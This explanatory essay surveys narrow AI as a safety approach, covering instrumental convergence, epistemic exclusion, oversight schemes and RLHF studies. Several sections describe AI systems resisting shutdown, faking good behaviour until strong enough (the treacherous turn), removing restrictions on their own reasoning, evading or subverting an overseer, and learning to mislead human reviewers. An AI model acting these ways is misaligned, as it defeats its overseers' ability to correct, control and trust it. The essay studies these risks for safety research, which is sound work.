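# Narrow AI as a safety approach: systems that do not model the wider world, and how easily they could become general

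## What narrowness is, and why it might make a system safer

Narrow AI works only on a bounded set of problems, called its domain, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes that proteins fold into. A narrow system can be superhuman inside its domain and useless just outside it. A general system is competent across most domains, including ones nobody built it for. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are general. A single model writes software, proves theorems and drafts letters, and its users increasingly let it work through long tasks on its own.

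Some AI safety researchers propose deliberately building narrow systems, which master one domain but learn little about people, themselves or the rest of the world. They hope such a system could design a drug but lack the abilities it would need to escape its operators' control. The main objection is that a narrow system capable enough to be useful would need only a small change to become general.

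A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings behave and how they respond to actions. Scope is the part of the world that the system has knowledge of and can reason about. A system can be very skilled within a narrow scope. The best Go programs beat every human player, but their scope is a 19-by-19 grid. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the nine rules that fully describe how a Go board can change fit on one page of code, while strong play takes a comparatively large neural network.

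### Why an agent might resist, and what it would need to know

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Much of the worry about agents starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to seek them. For example, an agent that runs a warehouse has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without malice, because it can't run the warehouse once it is off. It could probably also run the warehouse better with more money and more computers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates and lists the usual candidates: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and keeping options open.

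*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews a mathematical version of this argument by Turner and colleagues, who modelled an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, with shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. For most ways of assigning rewards to states, the best policy avoids shutdown. The reason is close to simple counting. If an agent could settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and the states were given values at random, "off" would have the highest value one time in ten.

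Researchers dispute how much this proves. Developers do not pick reward functions at random from all possible ones, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at everyone else's expense. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap earlier in the argument, which is that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what rational choice favours if an agent's desires are random, and still finds a bias toward preserving those desires and another toward choices that leave less to chance. So there is probably some pressure of this kind, but its strength is unknown. The case for limited scope does not depend on knowing that strength, because limiting scope works as insurance.

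To plan around shutdown, an agent with a reason to avoid it would have to represent that shutdown exists, that certain people can order it, and that some behaviour makes them more likely to do so. Bengio and colleagues also discuss the "treacherous turn", in which a system fakes good behaviour until it is strong enough to stop pretending. To do this, the system must understand what its operators are looking for and how its own strength compares with theirs. It would also need a way to gain power. The routes Bengio and colleagues mention, which include swaying leaders and public opinion, paying people to carry out jobs, and hacking infrastructure, all require knowledge unrelated to proteins.

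A system of limited scope lacks the knowledge it would need to plan harm. For example, a network that predicts the coordinates of a folded protein from its amino acid sequence has no human model, which is the part of a world model that predicts what people think, approve of or do. It also has no situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is, how it was trained, where it is running and who is running it. Even if it were given a harmful objective, it would not have the knowledge to plan for it. Similarly, Turner's theorem does not imply that a Go program would resist being shut down, because the program's states are board positions and none of them represents the computer being unplugged.

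Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour. A safety case based on what a system doesn't know is attractive because it doesn't require solving that problem. It depends instead on establishing what the system has learned, which is also hard, but designers have at least some control over the training data.

The case has gaps all the same:

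- A system does not always need a model of a thing in order to behave as if it had one. If shutdown cuts off reward during training, trial and error could reinforce whatever behaviour happened to delay shutdown, and no representation of an off switch need ever form. Moths dodge bats without a theory of bats. One would expect such habits to be cruder than plans and easier to catch, but that is an expectation.
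- Information is itself on the list of convergent goals. An agent that goes on learning while it runs has some reason to widen its own scope, provided it has any inkling that there is something outside to learn.
- Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems could collude with one another. They say only that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if the limits on their capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough.
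- The whole argument concerns loss of control. A narrow system that designs molecules could still help a poisoner, and a self-driving car can kill somebody through an ordinary mistake.

### Four different limits

Scope is one of four things a designer can limit. The others are autonomy (how much the system does without a person's approval), level of skill, and goals. People discussing "limited AI" often confuse them, but a limit on one can leave the other three unchanged.

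Narrowness is easiest to picture with a diagram from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. The diagram sorts acceptable systems from unacceptable ones using three overlapping circles, which stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at a task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the region where all three overlap, and the essay argues against building it.

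AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, has intelligence but not autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy, since it works unsupervised but does nothing except mow grass. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but it would still pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it would have so little generality. Keep the Future Human warns that systems with two of the three properties generally carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage.

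That warning doesn't quite fit the car, apparently because it matters a great deal which two properties a system has. A highly intelligent general system with no autonomy is an adviser that already knows about nearly everything. Someone can make it an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives a model memory, tools or repeated steps. The car would need to be given that broad knowledge to become a general agent. That seems the bigger job, although critics of narrow AI doubt that it remains much bigger when the car's domain is replaced by a more difficult one.

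The diagram has no circle for goals, but Bengio and colleagues include them in their own three-part scheme. Their "pillars of agency" are affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and each comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still have none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its observations does not, but it acquires a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Intelligence covers both knowledge and reasoning, so the scheme merges two of the other limits, scope and skill.

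Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They treat limiting a system's scope as a way to reduce the third pillar. This can be done by training the system on a limited dataset for one task, or by distilling it from a general model, which means training a new model to reproduce what the general one does on that task. They would also restrict a narrow agent's actions to its domain, so that a system for driving a car can only drive. Restricting actions has few drawbacks and covers some of what narrow training misses.

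### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Two well-known proposals sound like narrow AI and limit something else.

The older one is tool AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the group assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user, who can change the settings and ask again.

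Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool using two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action. The tool instead summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and the other options that scored well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows it in most or all modern software. He also saw no reason to expect the tool's summary to be deceptive, since the program isn't written to maximize anything through what it displays.

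Making an AI a tool does not restrict what it knows. Karnofsky had in mind a "tool-AGI", general in its abilities and "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same intelligence running as an agent. To advise someone on winning an election, it would need a detailed model of people. In his proposal, the safety comes from having a person decide whether to act on the advice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* challenges this safeguard, arguing that a system under pressure to answer well might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. This objection is much weaker against a narrow system than against a tool-AGI, because the narrow system's model contains no users to manipulate.

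(The phrase has since drifted. Keep the Future Human applies "tool AI" to controllable systems outside the triple overlap, so that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as one.)

The other proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the available observations. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over the theories and weighted by how well each is supported. The design allows no persistent goals and no built-in situational awareness, and the inference machine carries nothing over from one question to the next. For added safety, the system can make its predictions about a hypothetical world in which it does not exist, so that its forecasts cannot be disguised attempts to bring about the predicted outcome.

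So Scientist AI's design severely limits its agency but hardly limits its scope. Bengio and colleagues want it to model dangerous agents without being one. One of its intended jobs is to act as a guardrail, estimating whether an action that another AI proposes would cause harm, and it would do that badly if it knew nothing about people or deception.

Scientist AI's breadth allows a misuse that Bengio and colleagues describe. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. The loop adds a goal and actions to the knowledge the system already has, and the new observations can give it situational awareness. The same loop around a protein predictor would only produce more protein structures. Bengio and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches by using a Scientist AI as an extra check on narrow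 agents.

### A rival meaning of "narrow"

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, defines narrowness by who does the adapting rather than by scope. A system is narrow in a given setting if, whenever the setting changes in a way that calls for new behaviour, a human has to produce that behaviour from outside, for example by retraining the system or rewriting its prompt. Kriuk finds the textbook definition, intelligence confined to a single task or domain, inadequate for current systems. Calling a language model narrow because it "only does language" stretches the idea of a domain until it excludes almost nothing.

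The two definitions can give different answers about the same system. A language model is general in scope because it has absorbed law, chemistry, gossip and a fair amount about how companies test language models. By Kriuk's test it is mostly narrow, because people write the prompts and run the retraining. Kriuk also describes an equation solver that is extremely narrow in scope, since it can only solve equations, but less narrow by his test because it adapts itself by choosing its own step size and method.

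Kriuk's distinction is less clear than it looks, because the book also counts learning from examples in the prompt as self-reconfiguration, and language models do a good deal of that. The test does measure how much a system depends on human upkeep, which has some bearing on autonomy. But it doesn't help with the safety case for limited scope, because who rewrites a model's prompt doesn't affect whether the model has already learned about people and off switches.

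## Keeping part of the world out of a system's model

A Go program does not model people because there are no people on a Go board. Most useful domains do involve people. A system that designs drugs or runs a power grid learns from records that people made about a world that includes them, so its designers would have to take deliberate steps to keep people out of its world model. In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, described such a step under the name "epistemic exclusion". It stops an AI from modelling a chosen part of physical or mathematical reality, or allows it only a crude model that predicts less well than the evidence would permit. If the AI can rewrite itself, the exclusion must also be reflectively stable, which means that the AI would not choose to remove it.

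At the time, nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. Yudkowsky gave two examples of why it looks hard.

### The basement and the number 333

Designers might want an AI that is extremely good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. They could begin by withholding every photograph and floor plan of the basement, but whatever is down there affects things outside it. It might draw electricity, warm the kitchen floor or bring a repairman to the house twice a year. To predict next month's electricity bill well, the AI needs an internal quantity that represents whatever is drawing the power, and training on past bills will tend to produce one. That quantity isn't labelled as part of a basement and may not technically count as a model of one, but it serves the same purpose and gets more accurate with every bill.

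The other example is an AI that is a superb mathematician but never learns, and never cares, whether 333 is prime. It isn't, since 333 is 3 times 111. This follows from ordinary arithmetic, so the designers have no evidence to withhold. An AI that multiplies 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 gets 300 + 30 + 3. Casting out nines, a schoolroom method that adds up a number's digits to check whether nine divides it, gives 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so the designers would have to disable it for this one number. They would also have to keep the AI from noticing that the next prime after 331 is 337.

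An AI can therefore get past an exclusion by inferring the forbidden fact from evidence about other things, or by reasoning alone. Both are possible because most facts bear on many others. Training that rewards accuracy about the permitted facts also rewards any internal structure that improves that accuracy, and a disguised copy of the forbidden model often improves it most.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment theory, describes the disguised copy in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022). A concept's Doppelgänger is a separate piece of mental structure that performs some of the concept's functions. For example, a mind might lack any concept of a coffee cup but still compute how to move an object of a certain shape and density without spilling its contents. Benson-Tilsen expects that punishing a mind for thinking about something, or cutting out the part that does so, would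 by default lead it to build such substitutes. A substitute that copied the original concept piece by piece would stand out, but one that is partial, spread across many other skills, or assembled only when needed and then discarded can be hard to find.

People with certain brain lesions may sincerely report seeing nothing, yet reach straight for the handle of a cup. Someone who tested their vision only by asking questions would conclude they were blind. Similarly, an audit that searches an AI for a forbidden concept only under its usual name could miss the concept even though the system still uses it.

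### How small leaks add up

A short calculation shows how little leakage it takes. Let the forbidden fact be whether there is a freezer in the basement, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Let each permitted observation, such as whether the day's electricity use was high or low, agree with the truth 60% of the time. Information theory measures an observation by how much it reduces uncertainty about the fact, in bits, where one bit is enough to settle an even yes-or-no question. One observation here is worth

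1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits.

A filter that inspected observations one at a time would probably let that through. But by Bayes' rule, each observation that points to "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one that points to "no" divides them by 1.5. In a typical run of 100 observations, 60 point to the truth and 40 point away from it, so the odds in favour of the truth are 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to 1. If only 55 point to the truth, the odds are still 58 to 1. Most of the observations point the wrong way in fewer than 2% of runs.

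Blurring the observations slows the leak without stopping it:

| How often one observation agrees with the fact | Bits per observation | Observations that typically give odds of 3,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | about 100 |
| 55% | 0.007 | about 400 |
| 51% | 0.0003 | about 10,000 |

Ten thousand observations is a tiny training set by current standards.

All of this assumes that the observations are independent given the fact. Once you know whether there is a freezer, knowing Monday's reading must not help you predict Tuesday's. A hundred copies of one reading provide no more evidence than the original, so the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. Even if every pair of observations has a correlation of only 0.1 beyond what the fact explains, 100 of them provide as much evidence as roughly nine independent ones, and the typical odds fall to about 2 to 1. Designers might therefore slow the leak considerably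 by passing all the data through one channel with a shared error. This works less well for a system with broad data, because it can detect the shared error by comparing different kinds of sources.

Training would rebuild the forbidden model because the model improves accuracy on the readings the system is supposed to predict. A system that ignores the freezer can predict each day's reading correctly only half the time. A system that keeps a running tally of past readings, which is all its "model of the basement" consists of, soon predicts 60% of new readings correctly.

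Language models can combine scattered hints in a similar way. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on about 5,000 statements for each of five places with names like "City 50337". Each statement gave only the distance or compass direction between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added to the distances. No single statement identified City 50337, but together they implied it was Paris. The researchers then asked what country the place was in and what people ate there, without showing the model any of the distances again. Across ten training runs, the models consistently beat a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. In another task, models trained on one coin flip per example could report whether the coin was biased.

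Treutlein and colleagues designed the experiment as a small version of censoring a dangerous fact from training data while leaving indirect evidence of it. They found that the models did not reliably infer the missing information and failed to learn some of the mathematical functions tested. These failures are weak reassurance now, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, and both models are several generations old. A bigger limitation is that the models had already been trained on text about Paris, so they only had to match an unfamiliar name to a familiar city, which is much easier than forming the idea of a city from nothing. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about general models with a few facts missing than about a system never trained on text about cities.

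An AI's own training may be particularly hard to keep out of its model, because every training example is also a small piece of evidence about the training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists the hidden-city result alongside work by Betley and colleagues, who found that a language model fine-tuned on examples of some behaviour can describe that behaviour when asked. An exclusion meant to prevent situational awareness would have to account for this evidence.

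### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky conceded that a partial exclusion might be good enough. In practice, an AI rarely needs to be perfectly ignorant of the excluded part of the world while predicting everything else perfectly. It may well have to know that people weigh about 70 kilograms and stop at red lights, but neither fact would help it much in manipulating them.

The main intended use was the "behaviorist genie". In this literature, a genie is an AI that carries out the tasks people give it. The explanatory website Arbital describes the behaviorist kind as one that understands material objects and technology very well but can model minds only with an approved class of simple models, partly so that it can't manipulate its programmers. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which discouraged talk about what goes on inside people's heads. The entry calls the behaviorist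 genie one of fairly few ideas for restricting an AI that would make it safer to build while leaving it able to do something game-changing.

This system is wider than the protein predictors and Go programs discussed so far, since it would model most of the physical world except minds. Arbital notes that leaving out minds would block several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value, and that most of the general problems of building a safe genie would remain.

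The entry outlines two kinds of design. In one, the AI may be able to improve itself, and it detects internally when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds, then handles it with one of the approved models. This design needs a reliable detector for every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans have partly affected, which covers nearly everything on the surface of the Earth. For example, a warehouse's inventory depends on what shoppers want, and a river's level depends on when an engineer opens a dam.

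In the other design, the AI runs on known algorithms and doesn't improve itself, and its builders give it little ability to model people from the start. Human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI can work on it. If the AI tried to set up a new area of human modelling every second, somebody would have to check every one, according to the entry.

Some things should be easier to exclude than others. Arbital suggests that an AI could ignore distant alien civilizations, because nobody has seen any, so leaving them out shouldn't do much damage to the rest of its model. In the terms of the earlier calculation, no permitted observation agrees with the hidden fact more often than chance. People should be the hardest to exclude. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the entry that the behaviorist genie seemed so unlikely to become relevant that it wasn't worth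 thinking about until more urgent work ran out.

### Limiting what a system works out

Withholding data does not address 333. A system with enough computing power can fill gaps in its data by reasoning, so Benson-Tilsen considered limiting its reasoning.

That requires a way to measure how much information one calculation gives about another. Ordinary information theory can't provide one, because a fixed calculation has only one possible answer and so no uncertainty. But a predictor with limited time can still assign probabilities to several answers. In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (2016), Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, defines logical information as the change in such a predictor's probabilities for one calculation when it is given the result of another.

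Suppose X and Y are two hard, unrelated calculations that each output 0 or 1, and Z is 1 if their outputs differ and 0 if they match. A predictor without time to finish either calculation gives each possible output a 50% chance. If it learns Y's output, it can spend all its time on X, and it might become 80% confident in its guess about Z. Ordinary information theory would treat Y as uninformative about Z, because X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, whereas logical information counts the computation that knowing Y saves.

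The scheme has these parts:

- A person in a sealed room reads plans and approves or rejects them. The task might be to find a cure for cancer.
- An agent tries to produce a good plan. It has to request permission for any large calculation it wants to run.
- A knowledge base stores the results of the calculations that have gone through.
- A predictor, which is at least as good as the agent at every prediction, acts as overseer. Before a calculation goes ahead, it checks how much the result would sharpen its own forecast of the person's responses, and it vetoes anything too informative.

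The overseer compares its forecast P(H | K) with P(H | K, X = x), where H is the person's response, K is the knowledge base and x is the result of calculation X. If the second forecast is much sharper than the first, the agent may not run X.

The intended safety argument works by contradiction. Suppose the agent could use the knowledge base to predict the person well enough to find a manipulative plan. The predictor is at least as capable and has the same knowledge base, so it could predict the person well too. But the vetoes have kept the predictor uncertain about the person, so the agent can't predict them that well either. The argument is attractive because the agent shouldn't gain anything by disguising its calculations. If it labelled "modelling the human" as "thermal analysis of the kitchen floor", the improvement would still show up in the predictor's own forecast.

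Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the scheme works. Several of the reasons would apply to almost any attempt to limit scope.

Data and reasoning can substitute for each other. An agent with little data about people could find manipulative behaviour by thinking for a long time, and an agent with plenty of data could find it with a simple learning algorithm, without any single calculation that amounts to a detailed model of a person. An effective limit would have to cover the total of data and reasoning. The 333 exclusion fails because it limits only data.

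Harmless results can also become informative later. Suppose the overseer thinks for a minute, sees no connection between a result and the person, and approves it. As the knowledge base grows, the overseer needs more time just to read it, perhaps an hour per decision. Given an hour, it might see how the old result helps to predict the person, but the agent already has that result. With even more time, the overseer could work out the person's responses from scratch. No calculation would then tell it anything new, so it would approve everything.

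The most basic flaw is that anything useful to people also reveals information about them. Suppose the overseer gives a random document a one-in-a-million chance of being a plan that the person would approve. The agent then searches for a good cancer treatment and produces a document that the person will very probably approve. That search has revealed a lot about how the person would respond to the document, so a strict overseer would have to veto it. A looser limit might allow some information about approval and block the rest, but searching for a plan that deserves approval looks much like searching for one that merely gets it.

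The choice of what to measure creates another gap. Suppose the person either says yes, or says no and gives a detailed explanation. Because the explanation is hard to predict, the overseer's total uncertainty about the response could stay high even while the agent becomes nearly certain whether the answer is yes. A veto also reveals to the agent that the calculation had something to do with the person. A capable agent might also find ways to deceive or subvert the overseer.

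### Later work on hiding variables from a learner

Benson-Tilsen's scheme depended on a good theory of how to predict with limited computing power. Later researchers have supplied some of the missing mathematics, though mostly to improve privacy, fairness or training data.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a chosen family V of predictors. The uncertainty that remains about Y given X, written H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve. Usable information is the amount by which X reduces it:

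I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

Their main example is an encrypted message. In classical information theory, the encrypted text contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. For a reader who can't decode it, the text contains almost no usable information. Decoding therefore creates usable information, whereas in the classical theory processing cannot increase information.

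Designers can use this measure to test a dataset. They pick a family of predictors and estimate from samples how much usable information the dataset contains about the forbidden subject. The estimate comes with statistical guarantees if the family isn't too complex, but the result holds only for that family. A dataset that reveals nothing about people to one family of networks may reveal plenty to a larger family, so the test would have to use predictors at least as strong as the system it is meant to constrain.

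*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a system can learn from very little. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, started from short rules and a simple training method, with no human games. Classical theories of information imply that it therefore learned almost nothing, despite its large trained network. The paper proposes "epiplexity" as a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. A rough estimate is the area between the training curve, which plots the system's errors as it learns, and the curve's final level.

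So designers can't limit what a system learns just by counting the bits they give it. A Go program, however, derives consequences of the rules of Go, so there is no reason to expect it to discover people if it runs for long enough. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure matters for a particular task. It therefore can't be used to show that none of the structure concerns human beings.

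Other researchers have studied how to hide a specific variable. A neural network turns each input into a representation, an internal summary from which it calculates its answer. Designers might want a representation that is useful for the task but doesn't allow anyone to infer a person's sex. Zhao and Dan (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, characterize which combinations of accuracy and concealment any representation can achieve, both for sorting inputs into categories and for predicting numbers. The freezer example shows why accuracy and concealment can conflict. If the correct answer to a permitted question agrees with the hidden fact 60% of the time, a system that always answers correctly leaks 0.03 bits about that fact with every answer. A system can hide a variable completely without losing accuracy only if the correct answers are unrelated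 to that variable.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) considered a more ambitious goal, a representation that reveals nothing except the answer to the task. They accept that an attacker can infer some things from the correct answer alone, which they call fundamental leakage, and measure how much better the attacker guesses another attribute with the representation than with the answer alone. They prove that if this extra leakage stays below a given level for every possible attribute, the representation's usefulness for the task, measured on a comparable scale, can't exceed that level. The proof applies to every training method, but it assumes that the input never makes the task's answer completely certain, as when judging whether a face is smiling.

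A theorem about "every possible attribute" might be true only because of contrived attributes, so Stadler and colleagues ran experiments with about 13,000 photographs of faces and 12 ordinary attributes. They trained a network to predict one attribute and gave its representations to a separate attacker program, which tried to guess another. For every task, the representations helped more in guessing at least one other attribute than in predicting the intended one. A network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker guess whether a person was white, and one trained to recognize oval faces helped it guess the person's sex. When the researchers suppressed the attribute that leaked most, that leak shrank but another grew, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

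These results are less damaging to epistemic exclusion than they first appear. The theorem guarantees that something leaks, but a designer who cares about only one hidden variable can let other things leak instead. The attacker was a separate program that had labelled examples of the hidden attribute, so the experiments show that the network contained the information, not that it used it. But "people" covers a vast number of related variables, such as what people believe, want and notice, and the whack-a-mole effect would cause trouble for a designer who suppressed them one at a time. The theorem does allow an exception when the input completely determines the answer, because a representation containing only the answer then reveals nothing extra.

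### Whether an exclusion survives self-modification

Even if designers build an exclusion that works, an agent that can change its own code or design a successor may have a reason to remove the exclusion. In standard decision theory, free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's best choice, and it raises that value if it might change the choice. So an agent whose only goal is to cure cancer would do better at that goal without the exclusion if understanding its doctors would let it work slightly faster.

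Designers could respond by making it part of the agent's goal not to model minds. They would then need a definition of "modelling minds" that covers every Doppelgänger. With a looser definition, the agent could follow the rule and still design a successor with an unlabelled tally that does the same job as a model of minds.

Such an exclusion may also be unstable for a deeper reason. Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem* that an agent that doesn't yet know some logical fact has to give weight to possible worlds in which the fact is false. Once it learns the fact, it may stop caring about those worlds, which in effect changes its goals. Logical induction, a mathematical method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, solves much of the problem of logical uncertainty but doesn't settle how an agent should update on the results of calculations. Benson-Tilsen's point wasn't about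 exclusions, but it implies that an agent's acceptance of a restriction while ignorant is poor evidence that it would still accept the restriction after a leak.

In *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Lorec argues that exclusions are the wrong approach. The post concerns a proposal to stop an early superintelligence from thinking about distant superintelligences, which might influence it without any contact. For instance, they could run so many simulations of it that it concludes it is probably in one and should please whoever is running it. In Lorec's scenario, an AI that is loyal to people and has only a limited task reads a science fiction story about a mysterious adversary who may not be from Earth. It tries to think about distant superintelligences and notices that it can't. It reasons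 that its human creators may have installed the block with good intentions, but that a hostile superintelligence impersonating them would want the same block, so it removes the block to be sure. Lorec concludes that designers should make the AI's reasoning robust to such manipulation instead of hiding the topic.

The scenario shows a real weakness in blocking a subject from an AI's thinking. The AI can notice the block, and if it knows it has enemies, it has reason to be suspicious of any subject it can't think about for no apparent reason. But the argument doesn't support the comparison in the title. Lorec admits to having no idea how to build the robust alternative, so there is no basis for calling it easier, and also acknowledges that one scenario is open to obvious objections. A commenter on the post disputes the premise about distant superintelligences, arguing that an AI couldn't know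 which of countless possible beings existed or what they wanted, and that their demands would conflict. The ordinary usefulness of information is a better reason to expect an agent to remove a block, and it doesn't depend on that premise.

Lorec's example also depends on many things a narrow system would lack. The AI reads novels, knows that it has creators, wonders whether they are impostors, and can edit its own mind. A protein predictor that has never seen data about people has no block to notice, because none of its processing is directed at people and then stopped. If its weights stay fixed after training, it also can't remove a restriction. The instability therefore threatens the self-improving version of the behaviorist genie far more than the version built from fixed algorithms. However, fixed weights don't prevent leaks during training, and they protect the exclusion only until somebody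 trains the system further.

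## Systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave fuller reasons for keeping people out of an AI's world model, the main restriction on the behaviorist genie. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, so the system they had in mind might know a great deal about everything except people.

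Almost all the practical safety research of the time relied on systems that model people. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers proposed that AI learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant didn't want that work to stop, but they wanted somebody to develop alternatives too.

The argument depends on the difference between what people want and how they check whether they are getting it. A city wants trains that will run safely for fifty years, but its engineers check by spending an afternoon reading a report. An AI that learns from the engineers' approval learns what they will approve after an afternoon's reading.

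### Auditing a transit system

Suppose a city asks an AI to design its mass transit system. The engineers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they isolate it and run it on data from an invented city, then from some much stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Should the engineers now run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes?

Kumar and Garrabrant think that if an AI has no model of humans, a design it produces that looks good to engineers probably looks good because it is good. If the AI knows what engineers approve of, the design might look good because the AI used that knowledge. This risk is greatest when a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

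A toy calculation shows the effect. Give every possible design a true quality and an "appearance error", the amount by which reviewers overrate it. Let the two vary independently along bell curves, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Reviewers see only the sum. Three systems each pick the best of 1,000 designs by a different criterion:

| What the system maximizes | Average true quality of its choice | How good the choice looks to reviewers |
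|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| A formula with errors of its own | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| The reviewers' impression | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The reviewers' impression has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 impressions is about 4.6, and on average only half of that comes from quality. The formula in the second row measures quality plus an independent error of the same size, perhaps because its writer forgot about wheelchair users.

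The second and third systems choose equally good designs. Reviewers judge the second system's design accurately and can send it back, but the third system's design looks better to them than the best one available. A system's ignorance of people therefore makes inspection more trustworthy, but doesn't by itself improve the system's work.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that passing such an audit already requires some information about human preferences, which is much the same problem that Benson-Tilsen's overseer faced. Kumar and Garrabrant invite this objection because they measure independence by the mutual information between the system's outputs and human judgement, meaning how much you can learn about one from the other. By that measure even the first system in the table isn't independent, because good designs tend to win approval. A better measure would be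 how much the system's choices depend on the reviewers' *mistakes*, after accounting for quality. A system can have information about what passengers want, such as getting to work on time, without having any about the reviewers' habit of skipping the appendices.

Some pressure to fool reviewers remains even without a human model. Engineers who reject the bad designs they notice, and then rework the system, tend to end up with a system whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker because it operates less often. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment in training on human ratings, supports their view. It used up to 60,000 human judgements. Picking the best of four texts carries at most two bits, so the judgements carried at most 120,000 bits in total. Picking one of eight finished systems carries three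 bits. Engineers who rework a system pass on more than that, because they also decide what to change, but still far less than 120,000 bits.

### Evidence from training on approval

Developers now routinely train language models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that this can make responses longer and increase their use of lists, bold text, emojis and agreement with raters' own views, because raters favour these features.

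*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training also makes wrong answers harder to catch. Paid reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs' accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers about stories that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

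The experiment had serious faults, though its results look like the third row of the table. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the stories. So the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognized one, which left persuasion as the main thing for the language model to learn.

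Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without human reviewers, and they don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people. Still, the original figures are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The correction also fits the argument of Kumar and Garrabrant, who predict trouble only to the extent that what looks good differs from what is good. The two differ much less when the grader has read the story.

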